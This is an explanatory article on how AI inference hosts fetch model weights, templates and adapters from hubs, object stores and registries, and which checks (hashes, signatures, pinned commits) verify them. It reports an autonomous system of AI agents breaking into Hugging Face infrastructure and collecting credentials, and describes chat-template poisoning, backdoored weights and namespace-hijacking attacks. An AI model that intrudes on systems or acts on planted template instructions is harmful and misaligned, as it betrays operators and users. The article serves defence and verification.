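# How AI inference hosts obtain models from remote servers, and how they can check what they received

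## What an inference host downloads and whom it has to trust

An inference host is a machine or container that loads a trained machine-learning model and uses it to answer requests, such as questions typed into a chatbot. The host's software usually comes without a model, so the host downloads one from a remote server, often a server run by another organisation. Every answer the host gives then depends on the model it received.

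The model artefact is everything a host downloads to run a model. Most of it consists of weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, stored in one or more large files. It also includes files that describe the model's structure, files that turn text into numbers and back, and sometimes program code. Open-weight models are models that anyone may download and run. Their developers mostly publish them through hubs, which are public sites that host model artefacts in repositories. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, one of the most popular hubs, held over 2.1 million models when surveyed.

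An operator wants to know whether the host loaded the right model. "The right model" can mean several things, and a check for one of them can leave the others unverified.

### One model, file by file

Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with about 70 billion parameters (individual weights), is a typical case. PaddleNLP's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct Files*, a third party's listing of the directory, gives these main files:

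| File | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| model-00001-of-00030.safetensors and 29 more | 2.0 to 4.7 GB each, about 131 GB in all | The weights, in 30 pieces (shards) |
| model.safetensors.index.json | 58.2 KB | A map from each block of weights to its shard |
| config.json | 873 bytes | The model's structure and dimensions |
| generation_config.json | 189 bytes | Default settings for producing text |
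| tokenizer.json, tokenizer.model | 16.4 MB, 2.1 MB | The vocabulary, and rules for splitting text |
| tokenizer_config.json, special_tokens_map.json | 54.1 KB, 68 bytes | Tokenizer settings, special markers, chat template |
| README.md, LICENSE, USE_POLICY.md | 36.1, 7.7 and 5.9 KB | Documentation and terms of use |

The weights make up nearly all of the download. Each parameter takes two bytes, so 70.6 billion parameters come to about 141 billion bytes, which is the listing's 131 GB in binary units. The loading software uses the index to find which shard holds a given block of weights. One index on Hugging Face, visible in the commit *Delete folder huggingface with huggingface_hub*, lists a total of 65,527,752,704 bytes and places the model's output layer in shard 11 of 14.

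The configuration file is tiny, but the weights are useless without it. SemiAnalysis' *推理仪表板 / 模型* lists the values for this model: internal vectors of 8,192 numbers, a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, a maximum input of 131,072 tokens, and a constant of 500,000 in the formula that encodes each token's position. If someone changed that last constant, the model would still load and generate text, but the text would be worse.

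The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the numbered pieces that the model processes. The chat template is a short piece of code that arranges a conversation (instructions, user messages, earlier replies) into one continuous text, in the layout on which the developer trained the model. In the Llama directory, it is stored in tokenizer_config.json. Other developers keep it in a separate file. For example, another Hugging Face commit, *Add files using upload-large-folder tool*, adds a 159-line template alongside 130 weight shards.

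An attacker who edits the template can insert an instruction into every conversation without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack of this kind, in which a malicious developer combines harmless weights with altered code and metadata and re-uploads the bundle. The paper also notes that existing integrity defences rarely cover templates and configuration. A host that checks the 131 GB of weights but not the few kilobytes of template and configuration is therefore still exposed to this attack.

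Two other kinds of file are optional, and the Llama directory has neither. One is Python code that defines the model's architecture. Popular architectures don't need it because the loading library already includes their code. For example, swiss-ai's *Apertus 70B 2509*, another open 70-billion-parameter model, runs with version 4.56.0 or later of the transformers library, according to its model card. A repository with an unusual architecture may include its own Python files, which the configuration names and the library runs if the operator permits it. The other kind is an adapter, a comparatively small set of extra weights that changes how a base model behaves. The adapter and the base model often come from different publishers, so one running model can have two sources.

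### Why the weights travel separately

Serving software is much smaller than the model's 141 billion bytes of weights. If its makers built the weights in, they would have to ship them again with every security patch, for every model on offer, so they ship a generic program instead. In Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* model card, the command that starts vLLM, an open-source serving program, specifies the model only by its repository name, "meta-llama/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct". NVIDIA packages its own server for the same model as a container. The operator fetches and starts the container, which then downloads the model into a cache directory on the host's disk.

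Models and software also change on different schedules, and so do the parts of a single model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reproduces a commit history that shows fixes to one model's chat template on 18 May and 12 July 2026. A host that started in June and one that started in August could have run identical weights with different templates.

Google's announcement of a library for signing models describes at least three stages in a model's development: one team trains a large general model, another fine-tunes it for a task, and another builds it into an application. These teams often belong to different companies and pass the model along through hubs, and someone could tamper with it at each handover.

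### Hashes, signatures and TLS

Nearly every check on a download rests on one of three cryptographic tools.

A hash function takes a file of any length and computes a short, fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, which Hugging Face uses for large files, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same bytes always produce the same digest. Hugging Face shows a digest beginning 6b95423d for one 4.58 GB shard uploaded by Sao10K, *70B-L3.3-mhnnn-x1 / model-00001-of-00030.safetensors*. If a single bit of the shard flipped, its digest would be completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same digest. A host that already has the expected digest can compute the downloaded file's digest and compare the two.

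The comparison only checks whether the bytes are identical, so two files with the same weights can fail it. For example, the Hugging Face user jsulz published *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct bigtensor*, a copy of Meta's model with all the shards merged into a single file. The uploader says the weights are the same, but the merged file's digest matches none of Meta's.

A digest does not identify who published a file, but a public-key signature can help identify the publisher. The publisher generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. The publisher then computes a signature from the private key and the file's digest. Anyone with the public key can check that signature but cannot forge a new one. A successful check establishes that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. The operator still needs a separate reason to believe that the key belongs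 to Meta. A signer can also vouch for a bad model. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, says in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that signing does not inherently guarantee performance, fairness or robustness.

When a host connects to a hub over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser, the hub's server presents a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to the hub's domain. The two machines then agree on secret keys and encrypt what they exchange, so that nobody between them can read it or change it unnoticed. This protection depends on the authorities issuing certificates correctly, because a wrongly issued certificate lets an attacker impersonate the real site. Intruders broke into one authority, DigiNotar, in 2011. In response, engineers created public logs in which domain owners can look for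 certificates they never requested.

Even when the certificates are sound, TLS protects a file only while it travels from the hub to the host. If an intruder has already overwritten a shard on the hub's disk, TLS will deliver the altered shard intact, and the secure connection gives the host no way to detect the change.

### The parties between trainer and host

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) argues that a model reaches its users much as a software package does, with the same weak points. The paper compares training data to the packages a program depends on, training code to source code, the training run to the build, and the finished model to the package. Three of the threats it adapts from software arise after training: someone can upload an altered model, compromise the hub, or persuade a user to use a compromised model.

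The paper also responds to the objections that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are too unsettled for standard protections, and that any workable protection adds too much overhead. On urgency, it cites attacks that have already happened. On overhead, it reports that hashing every file in the Llama-3.1-70B repository, 263 GB in total, took 167 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, and that signing added less than a second. On unsettled tools, it argues that hubs can adopt signing first, without changes to the loading software. This is the weakest reply, because a host that leaves the check to the hub still has to trust the hub. The paper also proposes that publishers supply the evidence with the model so that users can check it themselves.

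Seven parties can affect what a host ends up running, though one organisation may play several of the roles.

The trainer controls the data, weights, template, and documentation. The trainer can also be a victim. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reports from October 2024 that ByteDance fired an intern for interfering with a training run.

The uploader puts the files on the hub and can change any of them first. The uploader is often the model's trainer, but anyone may upload a copy, a conversion or a fake. An attacker can also upload under somebody else's name by using a leaked access token, a secret string that lets a program act for an account. Researchers cited in the position paper found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face tokens, and some accounts can write to hundreds of models.

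The hub can replace files, point a name at different content, or serve one user something that nobody else receives. An intruder with enough access to the hub could do the same. In July 2026 an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of the hub's production infrastructure, collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls the company's later findings bounded, because the intruder could have had write access even if no unauthorised package shipped. A host that relied on TLS alone would not have detected any tampering on the hub.

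The hub relies on a storage service and a content network, a set of servers that keep copies close to users. Hugging Face's version history holds only a small text pointer for each large file, with the file's digest and size, and the contents are stored on a separate server. Whoever controls that storage can return altered or outdated contents without changing the hub's version history.

Many organisations add a mirror or caching proxy, an internal server that downloads each model once and serves it to all their hosts. Each host's TLS connection then ends at that server, which can alter or withhold files or keep serving an old copy.

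The cluster operator runs the machines. Anyone with administrator rights on them can edit the files on disk after the download, change the address the host downloads from, or turn off a check.

Finally, the host has to trust the loading library, which reads the files and builds a working model in memory. The library determines which files are used and whether any code from the repository runs, so a flaw in it can defeat earlier precautions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* covers three such flaws in one widely used library. Digregorio and colleagues found that most libraries and hubs only partially address the risks of loading models, often shifting responsibility to the user.

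CoSAI says that signatures completely eliminate the risk of a distributor altering a model. This is true of changes made after signing, provided that the host itself verifies the signature and its operator knows whose signature to expect. The host must still trust the trainer, the cluster operator and the loading library.

### Seven meanings of "the right model"

CoSAI sorts signed statements about models into three groups: integrity claims about a digest, provenance claims about the process and inputs that produced the model, and claims about properties such as a test score. A finer division is more useful to someone who runs a host, because a model can be right in one sense but not another, and each of the following senses needs its own check. For example, the merged copy of Llama has the wrong bytes but very probably behaves correctly.

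1. Name: the host fetched the repository that its operator meant. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports a wave of fake copies of the Qwen2 model on Hugging Face. One of the most popular contained no neural network at all.

2. Bytes: the files on the host are identical, bit for bit, to the files the operator expected. Comparing digests settles this, if the expected digest is itself correct.

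3. Signer: the person or organisation that the operator has in mind vouched for these bytes.

4. Version: the files are the current release and not an older one that the publisher has since corrected. An outdated file can carry a perfectly valid signature.

5. Absence of hidden code: loading the model runs no program that the operator has not accepted. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) retells a case from the security firm JFrog, in which the configuration of a supposed Llama model pointed to Python files that stole credentials. With repository code allowed, they ran before the library had read any weights.

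6. Origin: the weights came from the base model, data and training process that the publisher names. Publishers describe these in a model card, and nothing prevents a false description. Even honest records have gaps: *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier research that found the dependencies between models "often implicit and poorly tracked".

7. Behaviour: the model acts as its developer's description and tests would lead one to expect, and has no backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Meiklejohn and colleagues concede that a signature on its own gives the user no information about what a model does. If the trainer put the backdoor there, the name, bytes, signer and version can all be correct.

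## How model files travel from a remote store to the host

A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 GB, or 1,120 gigabits, so a network connection of 10 gigabits per second needs at least 112 seconds to deliver it. Operators make this transfer often. A cold start is the launch of a model on a machine where it isn't already running. *InstantInfer* (2026) lists four causes: a request arrives for a rarely used model, traffic outgrows the running copies, a developer changes the weights or deployment settings, or a machine crashes. In the paper's tests, requests waited 0.08 to 0.81 seconds for their first token when the model was ready, and the cold start made up at least 99.6% of the wait when it wasn't.

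Operators therefore try to avoid repeating the download by keeping local copies, sharing them between machines or skipping the disk. Each shortcut changes which program handles the bytes, and so which program can check them.

### From a hub

A download from Hugging Face starts with a repository, a revision and a file path. The hub keeps its repositories in Git, a version-control system, so the revision can be a commit, which is a recorded state of the whole repository with a 40-digit hexadecimal identifier. The revision can also be a branch or a tag, both of which are names that point to a commit. A branch is a mutable reference because the publisher can point it at new content. According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, the download command takes the latest commit on the branch "main" unless the operator specifies another revision.

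For each file, the hub's client library goes through these steps:

1. It builds a web address from the repository, revision and path, and asks the hub for the file's metadata without its contents.
2. The hub replies with the commit to which the revision currently points, the file's size, the location of its contents, and an identifier called ETag. Hugging Face's *Downloading files* explains that the ETag is a Git hash for small files and a SHA-256 digest for large ones.
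3. The library looks in its local cache for a file with that ETag. If it finds one, it downloads nothing.
4. Otherwise it requests the contents from the given location. For large files this is usually a server in a content network under another domain, and the library removes the operator's access token before it contacts that server.
5. It writes the bytes to a temporary file, compares the length with the announced size and moves the finished file into the cache.

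Many large files now take a different route from step 4 onwards. If a file is in Xet, the hub's newer storage system, the reply also contains a Xet file identifier, according to Hugging Face's specification. The library sends the identifier to a storage service and receives a list of pieces with short-lived addresses. It then downloads the pieces and joins them in order, as described in Hugging Face's *Download Protocol*. The library downloads files above 50 GB only this way.

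When the library downloads several files, it looks up the branch once and then puts the commit identifier, rather than "main", into the address of every file. All the files then come from the same version of the repository, even if the publisher uploads a new one during the download. A script that requests files from "main" one at a time can end up with a new template and old weights.

The operator can also download only files whose names match a pattern, which is useful because many repositories hold the same model in several formats. In Hugging Face's example, the files still missing from a local copy of GPT-2 totaled 5.6 GB. The safetensors file, the only copy of the weights that most current software needs, was 548 MB of that.

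The cache has three main folders for each repository. "Blobs" contains the files themselves, named by their ETags. "Snapshots" contains one folder of links to the blobs for each commit. "Refs" records which commit each branch or tag pointed to when the library last checked. Hugging Face gives the example of a small model with two cached commits that differ only in their README file, so both snapshots link to the same 321 MB file of weights.

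This layout determines when a host contacts the hub. If the operator specifies a full commit identifier and the file is in the cache, the library returns the file without sending a request. If the operator specifies a branch and the hub is unreachable, the library uses the commit recorded in "refs", so the host can start during an outage, though possibly on an outdated version.

### From an object store

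Companies often keep their own models in an object store such as Amazon S3. An object store keeps objects in containers called buckets and has no repositories or commits. Each object is a sequence of bytes stored under a text key. Keys can look like file paths, and a "folder" is only the set of keys that begin with the same characters (the prefix).

The host has to list the objects in the remote store before it can fetch a model. In the serving program vLLM, the *s3 utils* module requests the keys under a prefix and filters them by name patterns to include or ignore. An older version of vLLM then creates the matching folders on disk and downloads the files one at a time.

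Nothing in this procedure ensures that the objects belong to the same version. If someone uploads a new version under the same prefix while a host is downloading, the host can receive a mix of old and new shards. Operators can avoid this by giving each version its own prefix and never overwriting it.

A single connection to an object store is also slow compared with a server's network card. Clients get around this with ranged requests, which each fetch only part of an object, such as bytes 0 to 15,999,999. AWS recommends spreading these requests over many connections, and its *Horizontal Scaling and Request Parallelization for High Throughput* gives figures of 8 to 16 MB per request and one simultaneous request for every 85 to 90 MB/s of desired speed. A 10 Gbit/s card can receive 1,250 MB/s, so it needs about 15 requests at a time. Downloading Llama's 141 GB in 16 MB pieces would take about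 8,800 requests in total.

NVIDIA's *parallel download* (2026) reports that parallel ranged requests fetched a 128 GiB object from the company's own object store, AIStore, up to nine times faster than a single stream. This figure is the best case from the vendor's own benchmark. The client can either pass the pieces on in order or write each one directly to its final position in the file. Writing them out of order makes checking harder, because SHA-256 has to process a file from beginning to end.

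### From an OCI registry

The Open Container Initiative (OCI) maintains the standards for container images, the packages used to distribute most server software. An OCI registry stores each piece of an image under its own digest. An image also has a tag, such as "1.0", which is a mutable reference like a Git branch.

To download an image, the client first requests its manifest from the registry by tag. The manifest is a short document that lists a configuration file and one or more layers (archives of files), with the digest and size of each. The client then requests any layers it doesn't already have by their digests and unpacks them into a directory. The manifest also has a digest, so a client that requests the manifest by digest instead of by tag fixes the digest of every layer in it.

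Registries once held only container images. Version 1.1 of the OCI specifications lets them hold any kind of file, as a contributor to the serving platform KServe notes on GitHub. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body that hosts KServe, has a project called ModelPack that specifies how to package a model for such a registry. CNCF (2025) says the format treats model files as opaque binaries and includes only part of a model's metadata. A registry can therefore store and deliver a ModelPack model without interpreting its contents, but it can check the model for damage only by comparing digests.

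Ollama, a popular program for running models on a personal computer, uses a similar scheme. When a user requests a model by name and tag, Ollama fetches a manifest from its own registry. The manifest lists separate layers for the weights, the chat template, the default settings and the licence, and Ollama stores each layer under its digest. If the publisher corrects only the template, users download a few kilobytes and keep the weights they have. CNCF lists Ollama among the projects it hopes to integrate ModelPack with, which suggests that the two formats are not yet interchangeable.

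### Four delivery routes in KServe

Many organisations run their inference hosts on Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers over a cluster of machines called nodes. Its basic unit is the pod, a group of one or more containers that run on the same node and can share files. KServe adds model serving to Kubernetes. The operator writes a short description that includes the model's address, and KServe creates pods that download and serve the model.

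Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, compares four ways for the model to reach the pod.

KServe usually downloads models with a storage initializer, a container that runs before the model server. The initializer chooses a download method from the beginning of the address ("s3://" for Amazon's store, "hf://" for Hugging Face). KServe's download library supports eight kinds of source, including Google's and Microsoft's storage services and ordinary web addresses. The initializer writes the files to a temporary volume and exits, then the model server starts and reads the volume. The volume disappears with the pod, so the next pod on the same node downloads everything again.

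In the modelcar pattern, the operator packs the model into a container image. The node's container runtime, the software that fetches and starts containers, pulls this image and runs it as a sidecar, a second container next to the model server. The model server reads the model through the sidecar's file system. Red Hat's *Deploying models* recommends the pattern because the node keeps the image and doesn't have to download it again. At first, the model server could fail if it started before the sidecar was ready. KServe 0.14 fixed this by also running the image once before the main containers start, according to a KServe announcement reposted by API Evangelist.

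An image's tag affects whether Kubernetes uses the copy cached on the node. KServe advises operators to use a specific tag such as "1.0", because Kubernetes then pulls the image only if the node doesn't have it. With the tag "latest", Kubernetes checks the registry at each start. A specific tag saves time, but the node keeps using its cached image even if someone has moved the tag to another one.

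An image volume does the same job without the sidecar. Kubernetes pulls the image and gives the model server a read-only view of the files inside. This feature became stable in Kubernetes 1.36, and older clusters may lack it for years. For those clusters, Kliukovkin proposed a fourth route, in which the storage initializer pulls the image from the registry. KServe's maintainers were still reviewing the proposal when the paper appeared.

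| Route | Program that fetches the bytes | Node keeps a copy | Kubernetes can check the reference before the pod starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object store or hub | Storage initializer | No | No |
| Modelcar | Container runtime | Yes | Yes, if it includes a digest |
| Image volume | Kubernetes' node agent, through the container runtime | Yes | Yes, if it includes a digest |
| Registry pull by initializer | Storage initializer | No | No |

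The last column follows from the order in which things happen. Kubernetes applies its policies to a pod's description before the pod starts. An image digest in that description determines which bytes the runtime will accept. The storage initializer starts downloading only after the policies have run, so no policy can check what it downloads. Modelcars and image volumes give better control, but someone has to repackage the model first, and Kliukovkin notes that most models are never repackaged.

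### How long the routes take

Kliukovkin measured three of the four routes, all but the one under review. The experiment used a single rented machine with 8 virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and a disk limited to 125 MiB/s. The registry and the object store ran on the same machine, so the results do not include transfers over the internet. The test artefacts were 2, 14 and 140 GB, similar in size to the weights of models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each was a tiny working model padded with random data. The table gives the median time in seconds from when the pod was created to its first prediction, over ten runs (five for the largest size).

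| Route | Start | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image volume | First | 38.6 | 443.4 | 4,585.5 |
| Image volume | Repeat | 11.5 | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| Modelcar | First | 59.6 | 363.3 | 4,603.0 |
| Modelcar | Repeat | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Object store | First | 39.6 | 137.8 | 2,318.8 |
| Object store | Repeat | 30.0 | 128.4 | 2,441.6 |

Once the node has the image, the model's size hardly affects how long it takes to add a replica (another running copy). Adding a replica of the 140 GB model took 11.7 seconds with an image volume. With the object store it took 2,441.6 seconds, or about 41 minutes, because the storage initializer downloaded the whole artefact again.

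The ranking is reversed on the first start. At 140 GB, the image routes took about twice as long as the plain download because containerd, the container runtime in the experiment, writes the data to disk twice. It saves the layer as it arrives from the registry, then reads it back and unpacks it into a second location. The storage initializer writes the files once, directly to where the server will read them.

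The disk's speed limit accounts for most of the measured times. At 125 MiB/s, reading or writing 140 GB once takes 1,068 seconds. If the object store kept its data on the same disk, as the single-machine set-up implies, a plain download involved one read and one write (2,136 seconds), and an image pull involved two of each (4,272 seconds). Both estimates are within 10% of the measurements. The disk limit also explains why even the plain download took about 20 times the 112 seconds that a 10 Gbit/s network would need. Faster disks should give much shorter times, and an image pull may not take twice as long as a plain download if the store is on another machine.

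For a 140 GB model, the first pull is slower with an image volume than with the object store, but two starts on the same node take less time in total (4,597 seconds against 4,760). For a 14 GB model, the image volume is still behind after three starts (466 seconds against 395) and gets ahead only with the fourth. Kliukovkin argues that new replicas overwhelmingly land on nodes that already have the image, but the experiment had only one node, so it can't support that claim. When a surge in traffic brings new, empty nodes into the cluster, each of them has to go through the slower first pull.

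The comparison has other limits. Kliukovkin wrote the image-volume route that was fastest on repeat starts, and discloses this. The test code and raw data are public, so others can repeat the experiment. The comparison also leaves out an optional KServe feature that copies models from an object store to chosen nodes in advance, which would narrow the gap. The working model inside each artefact was tiny, so the times don't include loading 140 GB of weights into an accelerator.

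At the largest size, the storage initializer also exceeded its memory limit, and Kubernetes kept killing it until Kliukovkin raised the limit fourfold. Each replica needs 140 GB of free disk space for its own temporary copy.

### Streaming weights into accelerator memory

After the download, the weights still have to get from the disk into the memory of the accelerator, usually a graphics processor (GPU). The serving program normally reads them into the host's main memory, then copies them to the GPU.

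Estimates of how much loading the weights adds to start-up time differ widely. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, timed vLLM with six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Starts took 57 to 85 seconds, of which loading the weights took only 5–11%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, loading took 6.9 seconds and compiling the model for the GPU took 24.4 seconds. By contrast, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that loading took up most of the start-up time. A 16 GB model started in about 11 seconds when its weights were already in main memory, in 138.5 seconds from local block storage, and in 201.2 seconds from a shared network file system.

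Storage speed explains most of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues read about 15 GB from a fast local disk in 6.9 seconds, or over 2 GB/s. In the other experiment, the local storage added about 127 seconds for 16 GB, or roughly 0.13 GB/s. Kim and colleagues also cleared the saved results of earlier compilations, which lengthened the rest of the startup and so reduced the share of time spent loading. Faster loading therefore helps operators most when their weights are on slow or remote storage.

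One way to speed up loading is to skip the local file. A safetensors file begins with a header that gives the name and position of each tensor (a block of weights). A program can read the header, use ranged requests to fetch many tensors at once, and copy each to the GPU while others are still arriving. Run:ai Model Streamer, which *UMLoad* (2026) cites, works this way. It can read from an object store, so the weights never need to be on the host's disk. NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage, which the paper also cites, moves data from storage to GPU memory without first placing it in the host's main memory.

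With a streamer, the serving process is the only program on the host that handles the weights. They don't pass through KServe's storage initializer, and a scanner that inspects files on disk can't check them, so any check has to be part of the streamer or the serving program. With GPUDirect Storage, the bytes aren't in main memory, where the serving program would normally compute a digest. It would have to compute the digest on the GPU or rely on a check made when the file entered storage.

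### Copying between hosts

When many hosts need the same model at once, the store's connection becomes the bottleneck. A store that can send 10 Gbit/s takes 112 seconds per copy, so supplying 100 hosts takes 11,200 seconds, or over three hours. If every host that has the model passes on a full copy, the number of copies doubles every 112 seconds, and all 100 hosts have the model after seven rounds, or 784 seconds. Splitting the model into pieces that each host forwards as soon as they arrive brings the total time closer to the 112 seconds needed for a single copy.

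Servers that keep models in memory still have to load some from elsewhere. Kim and colleagues cite a production record in which 20–46% of loads missed the memory cache of ServerlessLLM, a system that stores models on the servers themselves. These misses happened most often because one model was spreading to several machines. Two other systems they describe, HydraServe and FaaScale, distribute a model across servers and prepare the serving program while the weights are still arriving.

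CAIRN has servers share a single copy of a model's weights. The servers connect to a common pool of memory through Compute Express Link (CXL), which lets a processor use memory in an attached device as if it were its own. The first server to start a model puts the weights in the pool, and the others copy them from there to their GPUs. On servers without a copy of the model, starting it took 11 to 21 seconds, 4.1 to 5.2 times faster than without CAIRN. The test used only two servers and an emulated pool, so a large cluster with real CXL hardware might behave differently.

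In all these arrangements, a receiving host gets the model from another host or from shared memory, and may never contact the hub or registry. If it has a secure connection, that connection identifies the sending host, not the model's publisher. An intruder on one server can pass an altered model to the rest unless the receiving hosts compare the pieces with digests from a source they trust.

CAIRN shares compiled code as well as weights. For one model, 34 MB of compiled files saved 27.2 seconds per start. The model's publisher didn't produce these files, so its digests don't cover them. Kim and colleagues found that two servers' compiled files differed in a few bytes that record timing measurements, so a receiving server can't easily check the files by compiling the model again. A server that uses these files therefore has to trust the server that compiled them.

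### Adapters fetched at request time

The routes described so far deliver a model before it answers its first request, but an adapter can arrive afterwards. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, so that the model computes with W + BA. In Llama 3.3 70B, an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix has about 67 million entries. With a rank of 16, B is 8,192 × 16 and A is 16 × 8,192, so together they have 262,144 entries, about 0.4% as many as W.

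Because adapters are small, one host can keep a base model in memory and switch between many adapters, for example one per customer. vLLM can load a fixed list of adapters when it starts. If the operator allows it, vLLM can also load them while running, either on a separate command or when a request names an adapter it doesn't have. When a request triggers the load, a plug-in looks up the name in a local folder or on a hub and fetches the files. vLLM then loads the matrices and answers the request.

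An adapter that arrives this way passes only through the serving process and its plug-in. The storage initializer has already exited, and an image digest in the pod's description covers only the base model. The person who sends the request may also influence which adapter the server loads by naming it. An operator can therefore verify the whole 140 GB base model at start-up and still serve answers shaped by an unchecked adapter of a few hundred megabytes.

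## Model names and versions, and how a request can reach the wrong model

Every model download starts with a reference, a short piece of text that identifies the files a server should send. Operators usually write the reference once, in a script or configuration file, and their hosts send it at every start. The files it refers to can change between starts.

### Four kinds of reference

| Reference | Example | Who can change what it points to |
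|---|---|---|
| Account and repository name | meta-llama/Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | The account's owner, the hub, and anyone who registers the account name after its owner deletes it |
| Branch or tag | main | Anyone with write access to the repository, and the hub |
| Commit identifier | 40 hexadecimal digits | Nobody, but the hub can still send files from a different commit |
| Content digest | 64 hexadecimal digits (SHA-256) | Nobody |

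Git computes a commit identifier by hashing a record that covers every file in the repository, the previous commit, the author, the date and a message. For large files, the record covers pointers that contain the files' SHA-256 digests. If a publisher changes one character of the chat template, the new commit gets a new identifier, and the old identifier still refers to the old files.

The usual download doesn't recompute the commit identifier, so the host relies on the hub to send the files that belong to the requested commit. If the host has a file's expected content digest, it can compute the digest of the file it received and compare the two. However, it needs a separate digest for each file, whereas one commit identifier covers the weights, configuration, tokenizer and template together.

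Branches are easy to move, and many people may be able to move them. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) points out that any member of a Hugging Face organisation with write permission can modify every model the organisation owns. The hub marks commits signed with a cryptographic key, but the study found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%). Without signatures, an intruder can commit under a legitimate maintainer's name.

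### A moved branch and a renamed account

If a publisher corrects the chat template, a host that downloads from "main" afterward gets a different template from one that started before the correction. The later host has the wrong model if its operator wanted the files they had tested earlier, but not if they wanted the publisher's current files. A library that looks up the branch twice during a single start can receive two different commits, which caused a security flaw in the Diffusers library.

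A host that follows a repository's "main" branch won't necessarily get the publisher's newest model. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that many publishers put major and minor releases in separate repositories instead of adding them to the history of one. For example, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 are in separate repositories with different names, so a host that follows the "main" branch of Llama 3.1 receives corrections to that model but not Llama 3.3.

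A model's name can also change. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, a member with write or admin rights can rename a repository within an organisation. Owners can also transfer a model to another account, for example after one company buys another. In both cases, the hub redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing hosts keep working. After a transfer, their operators may not notice that the model has a new owner, whose staff can now change which commits its branches point to.

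### Deleted names that strangers can register

The redirect stops working if a stranger takes over the old name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, explain that when a user or organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name. The new owner can then create a repository with the same name as one of the old owner's models.

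If the old owner deleted the account without transferring the model, requests for the model fail with a "not found" error until an attacker recreates the repository. If the owner first transferred the model elsewhere, the hub redirects requests, so they still work. An attacker who recreates the old name overrides the redirect, and hosts start downloading the attacker's files without any outage to warn their operators.

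The researchers tested the attack on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building and running models, which offers some Hugging Face models for direct deployment. They found several models that Vertex AI still listed as verified even though the publishers had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the account names, created a model under the old repository name and included code that opened a connection back to their server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container running it, which had limited permissions in Google's cloud.

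Google's verification meant that the model could run on Vertex AI. It didn't establish who controlled the repository, and it still applied to the name after the files had changed.

The same attack worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave the researchers the permissions of the endpoint serving the model and, through them, initial access to a customer's Azure environment. The researchers removed their code from the repositories after both demonstrations. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science, also offered several models whose names an attacker could take over. The researchers searched public code on GitHub and found thousands of repositories, including some well-known projects, that referred to such models.

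Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose publishers no longer exist and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. A model could still be deployed for up to a day after its publisher disappears, and a scan that checks only for missing accounts would miss a name that an attacker had already re-registered. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they describe no fix by either company and write that the risk still exists.

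The demonstrations show that the attack worked on two commercial services. They are weaker evidence of how common the danger is, because the researchers give no exact counts and report no case of a criminal using the method.

Software repositories have had the same problem for longer. In Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, Garrett Calpouzos of the security firm Sonatype calls the attack "repo-jacking by another name" and says some platforms have introduced "security-holding" packages in response. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), which examines similar takeovers of servers that connect AI systems to outside tools, reports that GitHub makes the name of a deleted account available again after 90 days. A waiting period gives operators time to notice the problem if requests fail in the meantime,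 but it helps much less after a transfer, because the redirect keeps requests working.

GitHub does not redirect requests for actions, which are reusable steps in automated workflows. If someone renames a repository that hosts an action, workflows that use it fail with a "repository not found" error, according to GitHub's *Renaming a repository*. The failure interrupts the workflows but alerts their owners to the name change.

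### The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter

An attacker can persuade people to choose a different model name instead of taking over the original. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, as openai/privacy-filter. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an imitation called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the original's entire description.

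The security company HiddenLayer identified the imitation as malicious on 7 May. Its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), says that the copied description linked to OpenAI's real documentation and differed from the original only in telling users to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without showing an error.

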